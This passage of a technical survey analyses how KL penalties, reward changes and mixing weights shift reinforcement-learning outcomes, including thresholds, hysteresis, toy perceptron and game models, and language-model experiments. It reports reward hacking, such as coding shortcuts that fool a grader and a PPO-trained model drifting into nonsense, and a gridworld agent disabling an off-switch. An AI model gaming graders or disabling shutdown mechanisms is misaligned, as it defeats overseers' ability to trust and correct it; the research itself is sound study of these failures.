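But the odds between two particular texts can reverse sharply without a sharp change in behaviour. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each independently plain or technical. The reference policy prefers plain by 1 unit of log-odds at each token, and each technical token adds 0.01 to the reward. Between the all-plain and the all-technical response, L is 100, the reward gap is 1 and β* is 0.01. The odds between these two responses reverse as β falls from 2% above β* to 2% below it. But the log-odds of a technical word at any single position are 0.01/β − 1, so over the same range, from 0.0102 to 0.0098, the share of technical words rises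 only from 49.5% to 50.5%. There are a huge number of partly technical responses between the two extremes, and the policy moves through them as β falls.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats this memoryless case in general. The best policy adjusts each token separately, and the total divergence is the length times the divergence per token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the analysis to text in which each step depends on recent context, and the best policy again settles into nearly constant transition probabilities for most of a long output. In both models, the reward is a sum of local scores. A response that must commit early to refusing or complying, with little reward for anything in between, is closer to the two-output case.

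We can describe such a choice by adding up the probabilities of all the responses that count as refusing, and likewise for complying. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the group behaves exactly like a single output with the combined reference probability. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) uses a similar reduction for right-or-wrong rewards, in which a policy's distance from the optimum, under an idealised training path, depends only on its current accuracy and the target accuracy.

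Grouping usually makes L much smaller. If the reference policy refuses 2% of the time and refusing has a reward 1 higher than complying, L is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. The refusal rate then rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.59 to 0.16, which an ordinary sweep would show clearly. A behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a million responses has L = 13.8, and the same rise happens as β falls from 0.086 to 0.063. For L = 100, the behaviour would need a starting probability of about 4 × 10^−44. The most extreme crossovers in the table are therefore realistic for pairs of texts, but much less so for kinds of behaviour.

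When rewards vary within a group of responses, the group's share can fall and then rise sharply as β decreases. Suppose half of a model's coding answers are honest solutions that score 0.8, and the other half take shortcuts. Nearly all the shortcuts fail and score 0, but one in a billion fools the grader and scores 1. At large β, the shortcut rate is close to 50%. At β = 0.1 it is about 0.03%, because most shortcuts score badly. As β approaches 0.01, the successful shortcuts become much more likely, and the shortcut rate climbs from 10% at β = 0.0108 to 90% at β = 0.0087. A developer who stopped the sweep at 0.02 would conclude that a weaker penalty reduces shortcuts.

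### Correct answers with equal rewards

When two outputs earn the same reward, β drops out of their log-odds. An answer that the reference policy produces 15 times as often as another equally correct one remains 15 times as likely at every β above zero. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to each other. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with β between 0.0001 and 0.25, where the correct answer that started out less likely never became the more likely one after training.

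The only possible discontinuity is at β = 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the two correct answers approach shares of 94% and 6%. With no penalty, they are equally optimal, and the outcome depends on the training process. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analysed a simplified model that picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. With a vanishing but positive β, this model keeps the starting model's preferences among the valid strategies that survive training, but without a KL term it collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

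*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows how such a collapse happens. In its idealised model of training without a KL term, the log-odds of outcome i over outcome j change at the rate p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j, where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20% and the remaining 20% are wrong, both correct answers have a = 0.2. The log-odds of the more common correct answer over the other then grow at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, although their rewards are identical. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because a then shrinks towards zero. A KL penalty works against the drift.

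GX-Chen and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, even with a KL penalty. They asked it to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula explains why 1 stays ahead, but not why some runs settled on 2 or why a mild preference would become a total one. Training dynamics such as those in Sinha and colleagues' model are a better explanation for both.

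Their remedy changes the reward. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks one likely response z from those that score at least some threshold τ. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

The added term exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all the good responses have the same probability under the best policy. In the 100-output example, with τ = 0.75 and β = 0.10, the rarer output's reward would change from 1.0 to 0.94, and the two outputs would be equally likely at every β instead of swapping order at β = 0.132. However, the method ignores any real difference in quality above τ.

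With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative questions, a model trained with MARA gave 4.1 distinct kinds of answer per ten attempts, compared with 4.0 for a standard method, and its answers scored higher on a reward model not used in training (1.45 against 1.32). A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average, but several of the gains were within the variation between runs.

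### Reversing the direction of the penalty

Some training methods penalise KL(π_ref ‖ π), the *forward* KL, instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref), the *reverse* KL. The forward version averages over the reference policy's responses. It penalises a policy for neglecting what the reference policy does, but not specifically for producing something that the reference policy rarely does. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy as

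π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula applies when the reference policy can already produce some of the highest-scoring outputs. Equally rewarded outputs again keep their original proportions, so this change of penalty does not restore variety among correct answers.

The choice between the reverse and forward penalties does change how abruptly a rare output takes over. Suppose there are only two outputs, with a reward gap of 0.25 and L = 100. Under the reverse penalty, the better output's share rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.00256 to 0.00245. Under the forward penalty, its share is almost exactly 1 − β/0.25 for any β below 0.25, so the same rise takes place between β = 0.225 and β = 0.025. At L = 1.9 the two penalties differ much less, with the swap at β = 0.132 under the reverse penalty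 and about 0.169 under the forward one.

Developers may not know which penalty they are using. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, may estimate the forward KL although its designers meant to use the reverse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four configurations of common methods for estimating the penalty from sampled text. Only one gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL on average. In another, the developer adds the sampled log-ratio of the two policies directly to the training loss. The penalty's average gradient is then zero, so changing β changes the amount of noise in training but does not systematically move the trained policy towards the reference policy.

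### From the ideal policy to a trained one

Real training falls far short of π*. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct answer. At β = 0.001 that is 1,000, enough to make a model almost always right on any problem where its initial chance of success was well above e^−1000. No training run achieves this, because training can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Cheng and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in each of 200 steps, about 1.6 million in all. An answer with an initial probability of one in a billion would probably never appear, unless training first made it more common by rewarding similar answers.

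Training can still make an approach common if it was rare, but not extremely rare, in the starting model. On one coding question in the same study, all 16 sampled responses from the starting model compared pairs of positions directly, but after training 11 of the 16 used binary search. Across six benchmarks, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that was missing from the starting model's 16 samples for the same question.

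Stopping early also weakens the link between β and behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. The training procedure also affects behaviour. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy and training again multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds ideally give the same result as one round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed this for the training reward, but the resets produced significantly higher true reward than the smaller β.

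The guarantee of continuity can fail in two ways. First, it assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. If the policy can represent only a single peak and π* has two, the closest fit under the reverse KL covers one peak and jumps to the other when that one gains the larger weight. Large language models are flexible enough that this may seldom matter. The second and more likely cause of failure is the training algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the success rate under repeated GRPO updates can have more than one fixed point for the same settings. Where a run ends up can then depend on where it started, which hysteresis requires.

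## Sweeps in small environments and games

Hysteresis can occur only if training can settle on more than one policy at the same setting. A *fixed point* is a policy at which the average training update is zero. It is stable if training returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if training moves further away. When only one quantity changes during training and there are two stable fixed points, an unstable one lies between them, and where training ends depends on which side of the unstable point it starts.

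As a control parameter changes, a stable and an unstable fixed point can approach each other, meet and disappear, which is called a *saddle-node bifurcation*. A learner at the stable point then moves to another one, which may be far away. Restoring the old parameter value brings the lost point back, but the learner is no longer near it. In small enough systems, researchers can calculate every fixed point and exactly where this happens.

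### An error penalty with two outcomes

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a model of reinforcement learning simple enough to solve. The learner is a perceptron, a network with a single layer. In each episode it makes T yes-or-no decisions, each based on a long list of random numbers. A second perceptron, the teacher, defines the correct answers. The learner receives a reward η₁ if all T decisions are correct and a penalty η₂ otherwise.

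Its skill depends on one number, the overlap ρ between its weights and the teacher's, which is 0 for unrelated weights and 1 for perfect alignment. The probability of a correct decision is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. If the learner's weights keep a fixed length, the overlap changes at the rate

dρ/dt = (η₁ + η₂) · P^(T−1) · (1 − ρ²)/√(2π) − (η₁² − η₂²) · ρ · P^T/(2T) − η₂² · ρ/(2T).

The first term pulls the learner towards the teacher, and the other terms describe the effect of noise in the updates. The pull contains the factor P^(T−1), so it is tiny for a beginner and much stronger for a skilled learner. Patel and colleagues found that this equation always has either one stable fixed point or three fixed points, of which the outer two are stable.

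With 13 decisions and a reward of 1, solving the equation numerically gives three fixed points when the penalty is between about 0.25 and 0.74. The table shows how often the learner gets all 13 decisions right once training has settled.

| Penalty η₂ | Fresh learner, or penalty lowered from 0.8 | Penalty raised gradually from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 25% |
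| 0.7 | 0.01% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A learner that guesses gets all 13 decisions right about once in 8,000 episodes. It has almost no successes to learn from, and the noise from penalised episodes cancels what little it learns. A learner that is right 91% of the time succeeds in 29% of episodes, and those successes maintain its skill. A sweep that starts a fresh learner at each penalty would therefore find a single threshold at 0.25. A skilled learner keeps most of its ability until the penalty reaches 0.74, but once that ability collapses, it recovers only after the penalty falls below 0.25.

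Patel and colleagues describe the change that comes with a rising penalty as a first-order phase transition. Small penalties speed up learning slightly, but learners take increasingly long to settle as the penalty approaches the threshold. The range with two stable outcomes is smaller when episodes have 8 decisions, and it vanishes when they have few enough, because success depends less steeply on skill in shorter episodes.

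The equation is exact only for infinitely many inputs. In simulations with 900 inputs, learners occasionally moved from the worse outcome to the better one. The two outcomes also appeared when the weights could grow freely. With 8 decisions, a penalty of 0.045 led to either outcome depending on the starting overlap, while 0.05 always led to the worse one. Patel and colleagues also trained agents on the video games Bossfight and Pong, but those experiments had no penalty and tested a different prediction about how strict the condition for reward should be. The evidence for the penalty threshold therefore comes only from the model and its simulations.

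### Learners that respond to each other

Games can also have multiple outcomes, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) studied agents that eventually choose each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/δ), where δ is the *exploration rate*. For one agent with fixed rewards, this is the smooth formula from entropy regularisation, which has a single solution. With several agents, the rewards depend on everyone's choices, so the formula can have several solutions.

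Suppose two agents each choose convention A or B. They earn 2 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. If each chooses B with probability x, B's expected reward is 2x and A's is 1 − x, so a solution must satisfy

log [ x / (1 − x) ] = (3x − 1)/δ.

When the exploration parameter δ is below about 0.32, both agents mostly choose A in one stable solution, although B has twice the payoff. At the threshold, they choose B 12% of the time in this solution. If δ rises slightly further, the solution disappears and the agents switch to choosing B 99.8% of the time. They keep choosing B even after δ falls again.

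That change is an improvement, but the same process can do harm. Suppose two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and hunting hare always earns 2. The equation mirrors the previous one and has the same threshold of 0.32. Hunters who start by hunting stag together switch to hare when δ exceeds this threshold, and they keep hunting hare when δ returns to zero. Exploration favours the action that does better against an unpredictable partner, which need not be the action that gives the highest reward when both agents choose it. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, a period of exploration multiplies the agents' eventual rewards by at least M in some games and divides them by at least M in others.

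A mixing weight can also have two thresholds in a game. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) considered agents that commit to giving each other a share of their rewards. If two agents each give away a share t, each receives (1 − t) times its own reward plus t times its partner's. They looked for the smallest share that makes cooperation *dominant*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do.

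In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If each agent gives a fraction t of its reward to the other, an agent facing a cooperator earns 4 by cooperating and 5(1 − t) by defecting, so cooperation is better once t exceeds 0.2. An agent facing a defector earns 5t by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperation is better once t exceeds 0.4. The agents must therefore share more than 40% of their rewards to make cooperation dominant.

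When t is between 0.2 and 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Two agents that start out defecting, and always make their best response to each other, keep defecting until t rises above 0.4. Once they cooperate, they continue until t falls below 0.2.

Changing the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection to 3 and 1 leaves the required share at 40%, but in the middle range each agent now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one cooperates and the other defects. Knowing the share needed for dominance is therefore not enough to predict behaviour at lower shares. The required share can also depend heavily on the number of players. Willis and colleagues found that in some games with many players, cooperation requires players to give away almost all of their rewards.

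### Selecting among fixed policies

Slow training can be mistaken for hysteresis, as with the lag in the three-place problem. In the toy mixture of fixed policies from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, where training gradually selects the component with the highest reward, the delay is easy to calculate. With two components whose shares are s_A and s_B and whose average rewards are r_A and r_B, the log-odds of B over A change at the rate

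2 · s_A · s_B · (r_B − r_A).

When A has taken over, B's share may be only 0.1%. If the reward then changes to make B better, B's share at first grows about 250 times more slowly than it would from equal shares. The outcome will eventually reverse, because only one outcome is stable, but a developer who stops early would conclude that the model was stuck. When the two rewards are equal and there is no worse component, the shares stay at whatever values they have.

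*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* also tested this selection in a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. The model first learned to answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the labels. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled B selected Bob instead.

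These runs cover only the two ends of a sweep. If a fraction q of the training questions had label B, Alice's average reward would be proportional to 1 − q and Bob's to q. The toy model therefore predicts a jump at q = 0.5 when Alice and Bob start with equal shares. A real network might avoid the jump by learning to answer as Alice on questions labelled A and as Bob on questions labelled B. The toy model rules this out because it uses the same shares for every prompt.

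### How often training must separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a *proxy goal* in three maze environments. In one, a mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the proxy goal of going to the corner works as well as looking for cheese. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals. They varied the share α of these levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone.

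An exact optimiser would look for the cheese at any α above zero, because ignoring it always loses some reward, though the loss may be very small. If the return on each level is at most 1, an agent that pursues the proxy goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore end with such an agent whenever α is no greater than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a general class of environments, but their theorem does not show that training will produce one.

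In two of the environments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy goal until α reached about 10%. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this. Much longer training made agents in that environment slightly more robust. The change may be gradual rather than abrupt, since in maps of one agent per setting, agents trained at higher α found the cheese in a larger share of positions.

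The threshold also depends on how training chooses its levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods train it on those levels more often. In the corner environment, all of these methods worked at α = 1%. The most flexible one, using exact regrets from a maze solver, worked at every positive α tested in all three environments. Estimated regrets were less reliable, and the same method using them did worse than training on random levels in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

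### Stages of learning in the corner environment

A simplified version of the corner environment shows how the threshold can depend on the length of training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the mouse moves on an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a uniformly random square otherwise. If the mouse reaches the cheese on step T, it earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate, so shorter routes earn more. Taking a shortest path to the cheese is optimal for every α, and for α above zero any other strategy is worse. Changes in behaviour as α varies between 0 and 1 must therefore come from learning.

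The agents passed through recognisable phases. The table gives the average policy complexity in each phase for α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Phase | Behaviour | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2b | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

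Some runs also included phase 2a, in which the agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese. At each transition, regret fell and complexity, measured by the *local learning coefficient*, rose. This coefficient is lower when a larger region of parameter settings produces nearly the same regret.

The explanation comes from an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and favours those with low regret. After n episodes, it prefers the policy with the lowest value of

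n · G + C · log n,

where G is the policy's regret and C is its complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, a simple policy with some regret can win early and a complex policy with less regret can win later. For two policies whose regrets differ by ΔG and whose complexities differ by ΔC, the switch comes when n/log n = ΔC/ΔG.

This formula also implies a threshold in α. Phases 2b and 3 do equally well when the cheese is in the corner, so their regrets differ by α · g, where g is the difference on levels with randomly placed cheese. If the complexities don't depend on α, the learner prefers phase 3 when α exceeds

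α* = ΔC · log n / (n · g).

With the measured complexities, ΔC is 203. If g is 0.1, the threshold is 0.44 after 50,000 episodes and 0.053 after 500,000. At 50,000 episodes, the learner's probability of phase 3 rises from 10% to 90% within a range of α only 0.0009 wide. This would look like a jump in a sweep, even though the optimal policy is the same on both sides of the threshold and longer training moves the threshold.

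Nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary gradient training follows this idealised learner. The experiments mostly measured when transitions happen within a run. They covered α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 runs at each of 12 combinations. A linear formula predicted the number of training steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b to within about 9%:

steps = −180 + 688 · α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

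Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the transition by about 200 steps, and raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 delays it by about 1,000. The transition is abrupt within a run, but its timing changes smoothly with both settings. The delay from α is surprising, since a larger α gives the agent more reason to leave phase 1. Some agents skipped phase 2b, including all those trained with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7.

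There is less evidence about final policies. With α = 0, agents learn to go to the corner wherever the cheese is. With α = 1, they learn to find the cheese without ever favouring the corner. At the intermediate values, agents eventually reach the optimal policy, but in the run shown in most detail, with α = 0.6, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 steps. The sweep has no values between 0 and 0.4, the range that contains the 10% threshold of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

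### From side effects to doing nothing

A penalty on side effects can have two thresholds for a different reason. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised actions that change what an agent could achieve if it had other goals. They gave the agent a set of randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The penalty for an action is the total change in how much of these rewards the agent could earn, compared with doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

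R − λ · penalty/scale,

where R is the ordinary reward and scale is the total auxiliary reward available after doing nothing.

When the auxiliary values are fixed, the best policy jumps at certain values of λ, as it does with a mixing weight. Suppose a careless route to the goal has a discounted reward of 0.98 and a total scaled penalty of 1.08. A slower, careful route has a reward of 0.97 and a penalty of 0.99, and doing nothing has zero for both. The careless route is best when λ is below 0.11, the careful route is best between 0.11 and 0.98, and doing nothing is best above 0.98.

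In one gridworld tested by Turner and colleagues, an ordinary agent took a direct route and pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.67, the agent reached the goal without trapping the crate, but at small values of λ it trapped the crate again. Above λ = 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and makes all the auxiliary rewards unattainable, so the penalty divided by its scale is 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. This upper threshold depends on the units of the reward, and would be 2 if the goal were worth 2 instead of 1.

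A λ that works in one environment can fail in another. In a gridworld with an off-switch, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. The same learning method left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1, but at those values it never completed the crate task. A version that planned several steps ahead, and so counted delayed effects, succeeded in both environments at λ = 0.67. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system operates to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

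### Why the thresholds don't carry over to large models

The exact numbers depend on details such as reward size, episode length and level design. They also depend on how capable the agent is when training starts. Most of these experiments begin with an untrained agent, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model begins with an already capable model. In the perceptron calculation, that difference alone moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.74.

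Researchers could also map these systems completely. The perceptron has one relevant quantity, and the open grid has 14,520 possible states, few enough to calculate regret exactly. A language model can behave in far more ways. It may have intermediate behaviours that turn a jump into a gradual change, or stable outcomes that no training run reaches. Toy systems show that a penalty or a reward share can produce hysteresis, but only experiments on large models can show how often this happens in them.

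## Language-model training: reward, penalty and KL changes

Large models are expensive to train, so researchers rarely test many values of a setting. Most of the striking examples from language-model training are *before-and-after comparisons* between one version without a change and one with it. Such a comparison can show that the change matters, but it can't show which of the four shapes the response has, because any of them can pass through two points.

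### Small changes to a reward

Xu tested the theory of unstable optima on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts concerned safety, human values or general tasks, and each class had its own reward model. Xu trained two models on the same prompts in the same proportions, but with slightly different safety reward models. The two models performed differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks that did not resemble the training data. Xu calls these differences significant and widespread.

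A third model had the same rewards as the first, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. On such prompts, rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness may favour opposite responses. This model's scores also differed considerably from the first model's.

Both experiments are before-and-after comparisons, and Xu reports no repeated runs at the same setting, so it is unclear how much two runs with identical rewards would have differed. If chance gave each benchmark score a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points and would exceed 5.5 points on any one benchmark about 5% of the time. Across ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such difference would be about 40%. Xu found comparable results with two software frameworks, which suggests that chance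 variation was modest, but gives no figures. Xu also does not give the size of the change to the safety reward model, and even a change that is small on average can be large for particular responses.

Even if the shifts are real, they don't require a discontinuity. Xu used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, at which even the smooth ideal policy changes steeply with reward. If two responses are otherwise equally likely, an advantage of 0.01 gives the favoured one at least 95% of their combined probability.

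The training algorithm can magnify small differences further. Xu's runs sampled eight responses to each prompt and normalised their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven responses score 0.900 and one scores 0.901, the best response gets a normalised score of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if the best had scored 1 and the others 0. If all eight tie, every normalised score is zero. An arbitrarily small difference in reward can therefore produce a full-sized update, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software usually adds to avoid dividing by zero. The continuity results for KL and entropy penalties don't cover this step, because normalisation changes the objective itself.

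The same arithmetic applies to the length penalty in Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), which subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which a response misses the requested length. A correct answer adds only 1 to the reward, so missing the target by 3,333 tokens lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does. When rewards are normalised within a group and every response in the group is correct, only length separates the responses, so their normalised scores are the same at a weight of 0.0003 as at 0.03.

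The trained models kept closely to the requested length and, at every length budget tested, were more accurate than a baseline that enforced a hard token limit. Because the result concerns a single penalty weight, it is only a before-and-after comparison for the penalty, but it does include a sweep of the length requested in the prompt. Users could adjust output length gradually through the prompt, although the penalty was fixed during training. The reasoning shifted from direct solutions at low budgets to deliberate self-correction at high ones.

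Larger changes to the reward do not always cause a switch either. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compared four Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of responses that satisfied every instruction about form fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. In the other three models, that share fell by between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse because the reward did not cover it, but it did not disappear.

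### Sweeping the KL coefficient

Early work on KL penalties described a gradual response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against an imperfect *proxy* reward model and then scored them with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. As a policy drifted from the reference policy, its gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the results of reinforcement learning with

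gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants. This curve has a smooth peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). A KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it had little advantage over early stopping.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, plotted training reward against KL divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems. With a larger β, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. Two ways of estimating the penalty produced similar curves at each β. They suggest this is because the model stayed close to the reference policy, where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

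These results are consistent with a gradual response to β, but only weakly support one. The horizontal axis shows divergence rather than β, and a smooth path during training does not show that runs with slightly different β end with similar policies. Reward can also stay the same while behaviour changes, as it does between tied optima.

Shah and colleagues ran a more direct sweep, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They implemented the penalty in four common ways, using one of two estimates and either subtracting it from the reward or adding it directly to the training loss. The first estimate is the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), for each sampled token. The second, ρ − 1 − log ρ with ρ = π_ref/π, has the same average but usually varies less.

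| Estimate | Where it enters | Average effect of the penalty | Result as β varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Reduces the reverse KL | Stable, with lower accuracy at higher β |
| Log-ratio | Loss | None, but adds noise | Stable at some values and unstable at others |
| Lower-variance | Reward | Reduces the reverse KL but increases the forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
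| Lower-variance | Loss | Reduces a forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower accuracy at higher β |

The two stable implementations showed no sudden switch, although even the smallest step in the sweep doubled β. The formula for β*, the value at which two outputs swap places, suggests why average accuracy might change gradually. With right-or-wrong rewards, the threshold is β = 0.46 for a question that the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time, 0.22 for 1% and 0.07 for one in a million. Questions in a test set vary in difficulty, so their thresholds are spread over a wide range of β. Average accuracy can then change smoothly even if accuracy on each question changes within a much narrower range.

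The results were very different with the log-ratio in the loss. Llama was unstable at β = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but stable at 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about the values in between. This implementation exerts no average pull towards the reference policy at any β, so Llama's apparent narrow safe range around 0.1 is unlikely to reflect a trade-off between reward and drift. The added noise may simply have done no harm in that run.

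The implementation also contributes to the collapse seen when the lower-variance estimate is used in the reward. This estimate is large when the reference policy favours a token much more than the current policy. Penalising it makes such tokens even rarer, which pushes the model away from the reference policy. For a single token, the average gradient of this penalty is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. These two gradients nearly cancel when the current policy is close to the reference policy, so raising β adds noise but does little to pull the model back.

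The two stable implementations also performed differently. At β = 0.05, putting the log-ratio in the reward gave Qwen scores that were on average 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions than putting the lower-variance estimate in the loss. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. A threshold in β found with one implementation may therefore not apply to another, even if both use the same model and data.

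A small KL penalty can also stabilise training that is otherwise unstable. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle using responses from outdated copies of the model, a common way of speeding up large runs. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable at β = 0.005 with either of the two implementations that had worked in the main sweep. Because this compares only two values of β, the change could be gradual or could occur at a threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.005.

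### A claimed threshold for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, report a threshold for it. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

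The best checkpoint from ordinary PPO won 70% of these comparisons on a standard benchmark, after adjusting for answer length. By the end of one pass through the training data, the win rate had fallen to 0.1%, answers had more than doubled in length, and some were nonsense. When a user asked for help with slides on chip design in aerospace, the model replied with phrases such as "enchanting architectural mosaics".

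Fu and colleagues observed that ordinary PPO and three methods that rescaled or clipped the reward began to fail when the proxy reward reached about 6.0. Two other methods kept the reward within fixed bounds. Their proxy rewards never exceeded that level during the first pass through the data, and they showed no reward hacking. Fu and colleagues conclude that a given reward model has a threshold above which its scores are unreliable.

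However, the model reached 6.0 in the course of training, and nobody set that value. Proxy reward, training time and distance from the starting model all increased together, so any of them could be used to identify the same point in training. The team also evaluated the model only ten times per pass, about once every 3,300 prompts, so a decline between two evaluations could have been sudden or fairly gradual.

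The threshold of 6 doesn't carry over to other reward models. A reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers learns only differences in score, so adding 10 to all its scores would leave its preferences unchanged but move the threshold to 16. Fu and colleagues report another boundary that avoids this problem. They used the reward model's scores to predict how often the trained model's answers would beat the starting model's. This prediction was fairly accurate up to about 80%, but beyond that the actual win rate fell. For a single pair of answers, a predicted 80% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

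They also raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Lowering a cap on the reward had a similar effect. The KL result compares only two values, ten times apart. The cap could better test the claimed threshold. If passing 6.0 causes the failure, runs with caps just below and just above 6.0 should end very differently, and repeated runs should show the same difference.

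Fu and colleagues found no reward hacking when they switched to GRPO, which does not use a second network to predict rewards. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell too. This suggests that the threshold does not depend on the reward model alone, though GRPO may never have reached the same high scores.

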